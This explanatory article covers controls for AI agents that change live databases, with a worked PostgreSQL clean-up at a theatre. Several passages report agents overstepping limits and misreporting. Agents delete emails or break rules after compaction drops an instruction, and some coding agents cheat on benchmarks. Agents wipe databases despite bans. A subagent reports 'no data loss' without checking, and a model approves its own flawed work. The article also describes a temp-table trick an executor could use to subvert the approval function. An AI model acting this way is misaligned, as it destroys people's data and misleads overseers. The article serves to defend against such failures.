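This check catches a wrong connection string only if the intended database and the connected one are at different versions, though Madden, writing on Prisma's own blog, lists that mistake among the errors it stops. If the test and live databases are both at version 7, the marker matches on both, and a migration intended for the test database would run on the live one. A fresh branch always starts with the same marker as its parent. The check verifies that the database is in the expected state, which protects well against half-finished migrations and unrecorded changes, but it doesn't verify that this is the intended database.

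It also covers only structure, not records. Deleting 412 members leaves every table and column in place, so the marker stays the same. Prisma has a separate optional rule that rejects a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` condition, but a `DELETE` with the wrong condition would pass. Madden concedes that no tool can restrain an agent that has the database password and opens its own connection.

Prisma 8 removes two older hazards. It has no command that wipes the database, whereas older versions suggested running one when they hit problems. It also no longer needs a "shadow database", a scratch copy on which earlier versions replayed old migrations. Prisma emptied that copy at the start of every run without asking, so anyone who pasted the live database's address into the shadow database field lost the live data. Madden links this to a July 2026 incident in which a developer found every table in a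 live database empty ten minutes into a session with an agent, though the evidence he cites for it is posts on X.

Prisma has also announced a service that would hold the database password. The service would try each migration on a copy of the live database, or back up the live database immediately before changing it. The agent would have only a token for requesting these operations.

For clean-up work on records, a club can add the missing identity check by storing the database's name, such as "live" or "test", in a one-row table that every script reads before it writes. A new branch inherits that row, so it will be labelled "live" until someone changes it. This error is a safe one, because a script meant for the test copy will not run on a database labelled "live".

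## Written records for work that runs for hours or days

An instruction to an agent may not last through a job that runs for days, but a label stored in a database works as well on the third day as on the first. Suppose volunteers at a charity typed each donor's address into a single box, and the charity asks an agent to split the addresses in 12,000 records into street, town and postcode. The director tells it not to change the records of anyone with a legacy pledge, because a solicitor is working from them. If each record and its notes take up 300 tokens, the agent has 3.6 million tokens to read, but models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can hold only about a million at a time.

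The harness can compact the conversation into a summary and continue the same session, or it can do a context reset, which starts a new session with an empty context window and a handoff file. Either way, the agent loses anything that wasn't written down. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the work to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing from the previous shift.

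The better choice has changed as models have improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, and Anthropic used resets to prevent this. The behavior was largely gone in Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the resets from a later harness and relied on compaction.

### What compaction drops

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a version of Summer Yue's inbox accident, with a similar instruction to wait for permission. The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction replaced its context with a summary. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%), and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

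Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on simulated office tasks. No model broke a rule while the rule was in its context, but after one compaction the models broke rules in 30% of runs. The clearest evidence that losing the rule caused this is that GLM-5.1, one of the seven, broke the rule 60% of the time when its summary left the rule out, and never when Chen added the rule back to the same summary. The rate also depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's, which is a reason not to simply use the cheapest model for summarising.

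Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. Violations of these rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms that models often follow unprompted. This charity's rule to leave its legacy donors alone is also specific to one organisation, and no model has been trained to follow it.

An owner may not notice that a summary has dropped a rule, because the job carries on. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on long programming tasks. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary had lost about one of the three rules and the tenth about two. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule doesn't come back. Opus 4.6 lost about half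 a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7, even though the harness's instructions were to include constraints in the summary. Compacting more often made no measurable difference to how well Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the tasks.

In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps the information it needs to continue the task. The charity's agent, for example, can split addresses without knowing about the legacy donors.

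They kept 81% of instructions overall, compared with only 17% in Wang and colleagues' main tests. Most of the summarising models in those tests were small, and the researchers put each instruction at the start of a very long conversation, often one joined together from several others. The 81% is probably closer to what a current product achieves, but more than a third of the "leave alone" instructions were still lost.

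Both groups that tried to fix the problem kept rules separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy lasting instructions from the user's messages into a list, which they added after each summary. The list kept over 90% of the instructions, and compliance in a test with two possible answers rose from about 54% to at least 93%. Chen put the exact rule back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main test. Rules also survived compaction when they were in the system message, the standing text that many harnesses don't compact. When the same rule was stored in the agent's memory instead, it did not survive, and violations rose by 45 points.

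### Four documents for one clean-up

The charity uses four documents instead of one notes file, so that text the agent has to update stays separate from text it must not touch.

| Document | Written by | Read by | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing rules | The director | The agent, at every start and after every compaction | Limits that hold for the whole job |
| Plan | The planner, with the director's approval | The executor | The exact changes to make |
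| Progress file | The agent | The next session | Where to pick up the work |
| Log | The harness and the database | Anyone investigating or repairing a mistake | What ran and what it changed |

The rules file can be very short:

```
Never change a donor record where legacy = true.
If an address is unclear, leave it and list the record number.
```

The plan divides the job into batches and gives figures that a program can check. The approval record belongs next to it.

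```
Batch 7: donors 3001-3500. Split address_text into street, town, postcode.
Expected: 487 changed, 13 skipped (legacy). Stop if either number differs.
```

The agent records what it has finished and what it has tried in the progress file. In guidance on long scientific computing jobs, Anthropic calls failed approaches the most important thing to record, because later sessions will otherwise try them again.

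```
Batches 1-6 finished. Batch 7 started: check finished_batches before going on.
Tried finding postcodes by pattern alone. Fails on overseas addresses.
```

A log line holds a fact with a time and no commentary:

```
2026-11-12 14:03:22  run 31  batch 7  donor 3214  town: (empty) -> Leeds
```

Anthropic's 2025 harness for coding agents used a similar division. In the first session, an "initializer" agent wrote a progress file and a list of over 200 features that the finished program needed, all marked as failing. In each later session, an agent worked on a small part and left the code in working order. Anthropic had seen agents without these files attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway, so that the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. It had also seen agents in later sessions find a lot of finished work and declare the whole job done. For the charity,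 the first failure would mean a half-edited batch, and the second would mean thousands of addresses that the agent never reached.

### "No data loss"

In *My AI Deleted My Expense Data (It Didn't)*, a developer who signs as P asked an agent called Daneel to clean up a project folder. Daneel passed the job to a subagent, which audited 49 files, deleted some and reported "no data loss". P then looked at the list of changed files and found `deleted: expenses/2026-01/expenses.json`, a month of expense records. When P complained, Daneel replied that an earlier migration had already moved the data to a file in a new format, and that the subagent had removed only the old copy.

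P settled the question by opening the new file and finding the transactions there. The list of changes had prompted the concern, but it could only show that a file was gone, not that any data was lost. The subagent's report was correct, but it had never compared the two files, so P calls the report "true by luck, not by verification". P doesn't mention comparing them record by record either, and a quick look could have missed a single absent transaction.

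An agent's report is written by the same model that did the work, using whatever is left in its context window. After several compactions, that may be a summary of a summary. Models also judge their own work leniently. When Anthropic had Claude test software that Claude had written, it found real faults but then talked itself into approving the work.

An agent's explanations after an accident have the same weakness. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's agent, after wiping a live database, attributed its actions partly to panicking when queries came back empty. A log could confirm the empty results but not the panic.

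The log therefore has to come from software that records events whether or not they appear in the model's output. Codex can export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests. When a security alarm goes off, OpenAI uses these records to work out whether the agent's behavior was expected, an innocent mistake or something that needs escalating.

When an agent changes a database by running a script, the harness log may contain only the command, such as `python split_addresses.py`, and whatever the script printed. A database trigger can save the old and new value of every changed field in an audit table. The trigger can run with its owner's permissions, so the agent's account doesn't need access to the audit table and, without it, can't alter the records. If a transaction rolls back, its audit rows disappear too, so the table holds only changes that took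 effect. Evidence of failed attempts has to come from the harness log.

### Resuming an interrupted run

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps each session's log outside the harness and only adds to it. If the computer running the harness crashes during batch 7, a new harness can fetch the log and resume from the last event. The log also preserves the conversation after compaction, so the agent can reread earlier parts.

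This may still leave one question open. If the crash came just after the database committed batch 7 but before the harness recorded the reply, the log would contain a tool call with no result. The progress file would list the batch as started. Only the database can show whether the changes took effect, and it can do so reliably if each batch and its completion mark are in the same transaction:

```sql
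BEGIN;
INSERT INTO finished_batches (run, batch) VALUES (31, 7);
UPDATE donors SET town = 'Leeds'
  WHERE id = 3214 AND town IS NULL AND NOT legacy;
-- the other fields and records in the batch
COMMIT;
```

If the crash came before the commit, the database has rolled back both the changes and the mark, so the new session can safely run the batch. If it came after the commit, both are saved. If the agent runs batch 7 again anyway, the `INSERT` fails, as long as the table allows only one row per run and batch, and PostgreSQL then rejects everything else in the transaction.

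If a volunteer filled in a donor's town during the interruption, the condition `town IS NULL` would keep the script from overwriting it. The script would then change 486 records instead of 487, which would trigger the plan's stopping condition.

Some steps do no harm when repeated. Setting the town to Leeds twice gives the same result as setting it once. But adding "address checked" to the end of a note twice duplicates the text, and repeating a letter of thanks sends the person a second copy. In a long run, an agent should avoid steps that can't be repeated safely, or leave them until every batch has finished.

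Batches also limit the damage from a bad plan. If the script puts counties in the town column, a person who checks ten donors after the first batch finds at most 500 records to repair instead of 12,000. At a minimum, the executor should wait for this check before starting the second batch.

### Whether documentation makes the work safer

In *Anthropic's Agent Harness Design Changed How I Think*, Ahmed concludes that a harness "is not orchestration code" but a set of files. That view is reasonable for a software project under version control, but for live data it leaves out the part of the harness that can block a tool call.

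The experiments with separate lists show that written rules reduce violations, but an agent can still ignore a rule it has just read. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. Some of the programming agents Salle and colleagues tested began cheating before their first compaction, so forgetting the rules can't explain why they started.

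In the forum thread *Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations*, a user's agent wiped a database by running `meteor reset`, despite an explicit ban on destructive actions. A reply suggested adding a general rule beginning with "NEVER" to the editor's settings, but the model could ignore that rule too.

The meaning of a file can also drift if the agent can edit it. In one session the agent writes "legacy donors: wait for the solicitor". In the next it shortens this to "legacy donors: solicitor", and in a third it finds no open question and includes those donors in the batch. Anthropic's coding harness guards against this by letting the agent change only the pass-or-fail field of each feature, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Feature Tracking*. The list is also in JSON, a rigid data format, because models are less likely to edit JSON casually than ordinary text.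 File permissions give firmer protection than either precaution. The charity can keep the rules and the approved plan in a folder that the agent can read but not write to, and the log somewhere the agent can't reach.

With those permissions in place, a new session can use the documents to continue the work, and a person can use them to find which step went wrong. If the log includes old values, the charity can also restore them. Neither the permissions nor the documents stop the agent from changing a legacy donor's record, but a row-level rule in the database can, by refusing any update from the agent's account where `legacy` is true.

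### Logs that preserve deleted data

In *Going YOLO With Claude Code*, an agent wiped a file and then recovered its contents from its own session logs. The blogger was impressed but warns that these logs contain everything the agent saw, including secrets the user may not know they exposed.

If a donor later asks the charity to erase their data, deleting their row is not enough, because their address may still be in the audit table, the session log and a progress note about unclear addresses. A log that programs can only add to makes erasure harder, because nobody can remove one person's details from it.

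The charity can keep most personal details out of such a log by recording only record numbers, times and results. The old values can go in a separate table. Staff can delete one donor's values from this table when needed, and they empty it once the time for finding mistakes has passed. When the job is an erasure, the old values should be kept no longer than the short quarantine before final deletion.

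Session transcripts are harder to deal with because they contain whatever the agent read. The charity can give the agent only the columns it needs and delete the transcripts on a fixed date. It also has to find out how long the company that runs the model keeps its own copy.

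## A worked run: removing duplicate contacts from a live database

A small theatre keeps its customer records in a PostgreSQL database, and the box-office manager asks an agent to "get rid of the duplicate contacts". The theatre, its customers and the figures are invented, but the SQL follows PostgreSQL 18, the current version in November 2026.

The `contacts` table has 48,000 rows, each with a number, a name, an email address and the time of the last edit, which a trigger updates. The theatre keeps all other customer information, such as a phone number or the need for a wheelchair space, in a table called `notes`. The planner's account can read both tables but write only to a separate area of the database called `review`.

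### The survey

The planner first counts the contacts that share an email address.

```sql
SELECT count(*)   AS address_groups,   -- 2,430
       sum(n)     AS contacts,         -- 5,120
       sum(n - 1) AS surplus           -- 2,690
FROM (SELECT count(*) AS n
      FROM contacts
      WHERE trim(email) <> ''
      GROUP BY lower(trim(email))
      HAVING count(*) > 1) AS shared;
```

There are 5,120 contacts in 2,430 groups, so keeping one per group would delete 2,690. Without the `WHERE` line, SQL would put all the customers with no email address into one group, and the clean-up would delete all but one of them.

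The planner then lists every contact in these groups, with the number of the one to keep, which is the most recently edited.

```sql
CREATE TABLE review.candidates AS
SELECT id, updated_at, keep_id
FROM (SELECT id, updated_at,
             first_value(id) OVER (PARTITION BY lower(trim(email))
                                   ORDER BY updated_at DESC, id) AS keep_id,
             count(*) OVER (PARTITION BY lower(trim(email))) AS n
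      FROM contacts
      WHERE trim(email) <> '') AS ranked
WHERE n > 1;                           -- 5,120 rows
```

In 2,430 of these rows, `id` and `keep_id` are the same, and those contacts stay. The other 2,690 are the ones to delete.

### The trial run and the 11,300 notes

The planner can't delete anything, so a separate trial program takes its list, runs the deletion and cancels it.

```sql
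BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;
SELECT count(*) FROM notes;            -- 61,450
DELETE FROM contacts AS c
  USING review.candidates AS d
  WHERE c.id = d.id AND d.id <> d.keep_id
  RETURNING c.id, c.full_name;         -- 2,690 rows
SELECT count(*) FROM notes;            -- 50,150
ROLLBACK;
```

As PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows* explains, the `RETURNING` clause gives the program the content of each deleted row, so the program can save the exact list of names before it rolls back. The number of deleted rows is worth checking even when there is no error message. According to PostgreSQL's *DELETE*, a trigger can suppress some of the deletions, and a command that deletes nothing still counts as successful.

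Here the list has the expected 2,690 rows, but 11,300 notes have gone too. The planner looks up which tables refer to `contacts`:

```sql
SELECT conrelid::regclass, confdeltype
FROM pg_constraint
WHERE contype = 'f' AND confrelid = 'contacts'::regclass;   -- notes | c
```

The `c` stands for cascade. This rule makes sense when a customer leaves. The PostgreSQL manual suggests `CASCADE` where one record is a component of another and can't exist without it, and a note about a customer is useless once the customer has gone. But when the theatre deletes a duplicate, the customer is still in the database under another number, so the notes should be kept under that number.

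The planner therefore adds a step before the deletion:

```sql
UPDATE notes AS n
  SET contact_id = d.keep_id
  FROM review.candidates AS d
  WHERE n.contact_id = d.id AND d.id <> d.keep_id;   -- UPDATE 11300
```

The trial program runs both steps in one transaction and cancels them. This time the number of notes is 61,450 before and after.

### The approval request

Before the request goes to the manager, an assistant in the box office checks 60 of the 2,690 contacts, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. The manager then sees this:

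```
REMOVE DUPLICATE CONTACTS

You asked:    "Get rid of the duplicate contacts"
Database:     Box office, LIVE
Rule:         If contacts share an email address, keep the one
              edited most recently.
Remove:       2,690 of 48,000 contacts
Notes:        11,300 move to the contact that stays. None deleted.
Way back:     Removed contacts stay in quarantine for 30 days.
              Permanent deletion needs a second approval.
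Checked:      60 chosen at random, no errors found

Most doubtful first:
  REMOVE  Peter Hale     KEEP  Joan Hale
  REMOVE  Liz Moran      KEEP  Elizabeth Moran
  REMOVE  D. Okafor      KEEP  Dele Okafor

[See all 2,690]   [Approve]   [Reject]
```

The program fills in the figures from the trial run and puts pairs with different names at the top. The manager knows the Hales, a married couple who share an email address and each have a season ticket. The manager rejects the request and explains why.

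### A stricter rule

The planner changes the rule so that two contacts count as duplicates only if they have the same email address and the same name. In the SQL, both `PARTITION BY` clauses become:

```sql
PARTITION BY lower(trim(email)), lower(trim(full_name))
```

| | Same email address | Same address and name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | 2,430 | 2,080 |
| Contacts in those groups | 5,120 | 4,360 |
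| Contacts to remove | 2,690 | 2,280 |
| Notes to move | 11,300 | 9,570 |

The new rule removes 410 fewer contacts. The assistant checks these and finds that 66 are different people, mostly couples. The other 344 appear to be real duplicates, such as Liz and Elizabeth Moran, and they stay in the table. The theatre can accept this because a leftover duplicate may only mean sending a second brochure, while removing Peter Hale could have made it lose track of his season ticket.

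### What a clean sample of 60 allows

The assistant wasn't careless in its check. If 66 of 2,690 contacts are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include none of them about 22% of the time.

More generally, if a share *p* of the list is wrong, the chance that *n* random rows are all correct is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 60 rows, it falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%. So a clean sample of 60 rules out error rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* rows without an error. For the first list, that is 3/60, or 5%, which is about 134 of the 2,690 contacts.

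The assistant would have to check about 300 rows to lower the limit to 1%, and 27 wrong deletions would still be possible. The calculation also assumes that the assistant recognises every error in the sample. If it notices only half of them, the limit after 60 clean rows is about 10%, or 269 contacts.

If one contact on the list were wrong, a sample of 300 would include it 11% of the time. Somebody would have to read 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding it.

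Checking a sample can therefore put an upper limit on the number of wrong contacts, but it can't show which ones they all are. That is enough if the theatre can reverse the change, because staff can restore a contact when they find the mistake. A sample alone can't justify permanent deletion, because any customers wrongly included in the unchecked part of the list would be lost for good.

The assistant checks 300 rows of the new list, which takes an hour and forty minutes at 20 seconds each, and finds no errors. Up to about 23 of the 2,280 could still be wrong. The manager approves only the move to quarantine.

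### A function that runs only the approved change

When the manager presses "Approve", a program running under the manager's login copies the list of 4,360 contacts to a table called `approved_rows`, which no agent can write to. The list includes both the contacts to keep and those to remove, with the time each was last edited. The program also stores approval number 9, with the three counts the run has to match. It does this only if the list is still the one on the screen.

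The executor's account can't read or change any of the theatre's tables. It can call one function, which takes the number of an approval:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION boxoffice.run_approved(approval int) RETURNS void
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = boxoffice, pg_temp AS $$
DECLARE
  ok         approvals%ROWTYPE;
  n_seen     bigint;
  n_moved    bigint;
  n_removed  bigint;
BEGIN
  -- 1. Use up the approval.
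  UPDATE approvals SET used_at = now()
    WHERE id = approval AND used_at IS NULL
    RETURNING * INTO ok;
  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'no unused approval %', approval;
  END IF;

  -- 2. Lock the contacts that nobody has edited since.
  PERFORM 1 FROM contacts AS c
    JOIN approved_rows AS a
      ON a.id = c.id AND a.updated_at = c.updated_at
    WHERE a.approval_id = approval
    FOR UPDATE OF c;
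  GET DIAGNOSTICS n_seen = ROW_COUNT;

  -- 3. Move the notes and record where each came from.
  WITH m AS (
    UPDATE notes SET contact_id = a.keep_id
      FROM approved_rows AS a
      WHERE a.approval_id = approval
        AND notes.contact_id = a.id AND a.id <> a.keep_id
      RETURNING notes.id AS note_id, a.id AS old_contact)
  INSERT INTO moved_notes
    SELECT approval, note_id, old_contact FROM m;
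  GET DIAGNOSTICS n_moved = ROW_COUNT;

  -- 4. Move the duplicates to quarantine.
  WITH r AS (
    DELETE FROM contacts USING approved_rows AS a
      WHERE a.approval_id = approval
        AND contacts.id = a.id AND a.id <> a.keep_id
      RETURNING contacts.*)
  INSERT INTO quarantine SELECT approval, r.* FROM r;
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n_removed = ROW_COUNT;

  -- 5. Cancel everything unless all three counts match.
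  IF (n_seen, n_moved, n_removed)
     IS DISTINCT FROM (ok.seen, ok.moved, ok.removed) THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'counts differ from approval %', approval;
  END IF;
END $$;
```

For approval 9, the three counts are 4,360 unchanged contacts, 9,570 moved notes and 2,280 removed contacts. If any count differs, `RAISE EXCEPTION` stops the function and PostgreSQL undoes all the function's changes.

Steps 3 and 4 each use a pattern from the PostgreSQL manual, which Crunchy Data's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)* reproduces. A `DELETE` returns the rows it removes, and an `INSERT` in the same statement saves them elsewhere. The two steps are separate statements because the notes have to move before the contacts are deleted. If the steps were combined, their parts would run in an unpredictable order, according to the manual.

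`SECURITY DEFINER` makes the function run with its owner's permissions, so an executor with no access to `contacts` can call it to remove rows from that table. By default, PostgreSQL searches the session's temporary tables first. An executor could therefore create a temporary table named `approved_rows`, fill it with contacts of its own choosing and call the function, which would then use the false list. To prevent this, the function searches the trusted area first and `pg_temp`, which holds the temporary tables, last, as PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* recommends. No agent's account may create tables in `boxoffice`, because the same trick would work there.

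PostgreSQL also lets every account call a new function unless someone withdraws that permission, so the planner could have called this one too. The administrator fixes this in the same transaction that creates the function, which leaves no moment when it is open to everyone:

```sql
REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION boxoffice.run_approved(int) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA boxoffice TO executor;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION boxoffice.run_approved(int) TO executor;
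```

All that remains for the executor, which can be a short script, is to run `SELECT boxoffice.run_approved(9);`.

### Thirty days in quarantine

The contacts are now out of the staff's way but still exist. Staff have already checked a sample of 300 of the 2,280 contacts, and they use the 30 days to read the other 1,980. They read 66 a day, which takes about 22 minutes.

Some mistakes come to light this way. One customer appears to have both a student discount and a pensioner's discount, and turns out to be a father and son with the same name and a shared email address. The stricter rule couldn't tell them apart. To restore the son, whose number is 20417, the manager's program runs:

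```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO contacts (id, full_name, email, updated_at)
  SELECT id, full_name, email, updated_at
  FROM quarantine WHERE id = 20417;
UPDATE notes SET contact_id = m.old_contact
  FROM moved_notes AS m
  WHERE m.note_id = notes.id AND m.old_contact = 20417;
DELETE FROM quarantine WHERE id = 20417;
COMMIT;
```

The son's old notes go back to his record because the function saved where each one came from. Staff have to sort out by hand any notes they've added to the father's record since the run.

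By the end of the month, staff have restored four contacts, three after reading the list and one after a customer phoned to ask about his booking. Thirty days is a reasonable wait here only because somebody reads every row. If the theatre relied only on complaints, it would need much longer, since some subscribers get in touch once a year.

If a customer asks the theatre to erase their details during the month, staff have to search the quarantine table as well as `contacts`.

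### The second sign-off

On day 30, the manager receives another request. The contacts stay in quarantine until someone decides whether to delete them, even if the manager is on holiday.

```
PERMANENTLY DELETE CONTACTS IN QUARANTINE

The deletion covers 2,276 contacts, because 4 of the 2,280 removed contacts were restored. Staff have read every row. The contacts have no linked data, since their notes were moved on day 0. Backups are made nightly and kept for 90 days, and the last one with these contacts expires on day 120.

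[Delete, let backups expire]   [Delete, and ask about backups]
[Keep in quarantine]
```

Every nightly backup so far includes the contacts, because the quarantine table is part of the same database. After the deletion, the theatre can still recover a contact from a backup until day 120, when the deletion becomes permanent. The manager has to decide whether that is acceptable.

For duplicates, it's an advantage that backups still hold the deleted records. Destroying those copies early would do little for anyone's privacy, because the theatre still has the same people's details in its live table. A nightly backup usually contains the whole database, so destroying it would also remove the theatre's protection against other accidents.

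The manager lets the backups expire. The program deletes the 2,276 contacts, again inside a transaction that it commits only if the count is right. The program also leaves the administrator a reminder to repeat the clean-up, with a new list and a new approval, if the theatre ever restores a backup from before day 0.

### If the connection drops

Suppose the executor calls the function on day 0 and the network fails before a reply arrives. The executor then has no record of whether the contacts moved.

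PostgreSQL rolls back an open transaction when a connection ends, but the executor can't assume that the data is unchanged after it loses its connection. According to the PostgreSQL manual, the server will probably finish a command that is already changing data before it notices that the connection has gone. The server may then commit the result, because the executor's one-line call has no `BEGIN`.

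The executor can simply reconnect and call the function again with the same number. There are three possibilities:

- The server cancelled the first call. The approval is unused again, because the rollback undid that change too, and the second call does the work.
- The first call succeeded. Step 1 finds no unused approval and stops, so nothing happens twice.
- The first call is still running. The second one waits at step 1 until the first has finished, then checks the approval again. It stops if the first call succeeded and does the work if it failed.

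The last case works because of PostgreSQL's default mode, Read Committed. When two commands try to change the same row, the later one waits for the earlier one and then tests its condition again on the new version of the row. If the first call has committed, `used_at` is no longer empty, so the second call's condition fails.

### If someone edits a contact after the approval

An hour after the manager approves the list, but before the executor runs, a customer named Ruth Adeyemi phones to update her email address. The theatre has two entries for her with the same email address, and the older entry is due for removal. The assistant happens to open that entry and changes the address there.

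Step 2 catches this because the edit changed `updated_at`. The function finds 4,359 unchanged contacts instead of 4,360, so step 5 cancels the run. A check on the number of deleted rows would miss the problem. Her contact still has the same number, so the function would still remove 2,280 rows and leave the theatre with the entry that has her old address.

This also works if the assistant is saving the change while the function runs. Step 2 waits for the edit to finish, then tests the contact again. The times no longer match, so it leaves the contact out of the count.

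Comparing the times is still necessary under a stricter transaction mode. Under Repeatable Read, PostgreSQL stops a transaction with the error `could not serialize access due to concurrent update` if it tries to change a row that someone else has changed since the transaction began. But the assistant edited Ruth's contact before the function started, so PostgreSQL wouldn't raise this error.

The same step protects the contacts that stay. If the assistant had edited Ruth's newer entry instead, or deleted it, the count would also be one short. Once step 2 has locked the contacts, nobody can attach a new note to any of them until the run finishes. If someone added a note to one of the 2,280 duplicates before the lock, the function would move 9,571 notes instead of 9,570 and cancel the run.

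Because the check is this strict, one edit to a listed contact cancels the whole run. If staff edit 20 contacts on an ordinary day, spread evenly over the 48,000, about two of those edits will fall on the 4,360 in the list, so a run that waits a full day for approval will usually be cancelled. The theatre can avoid most of these cancellations by making a fresh list just before the manager looks at it and running the function as soon as the manager approves. After Ruth's call, the planner makes a new list, and the manager has to approve it again. The program shows the one contact that has changed since the last request.
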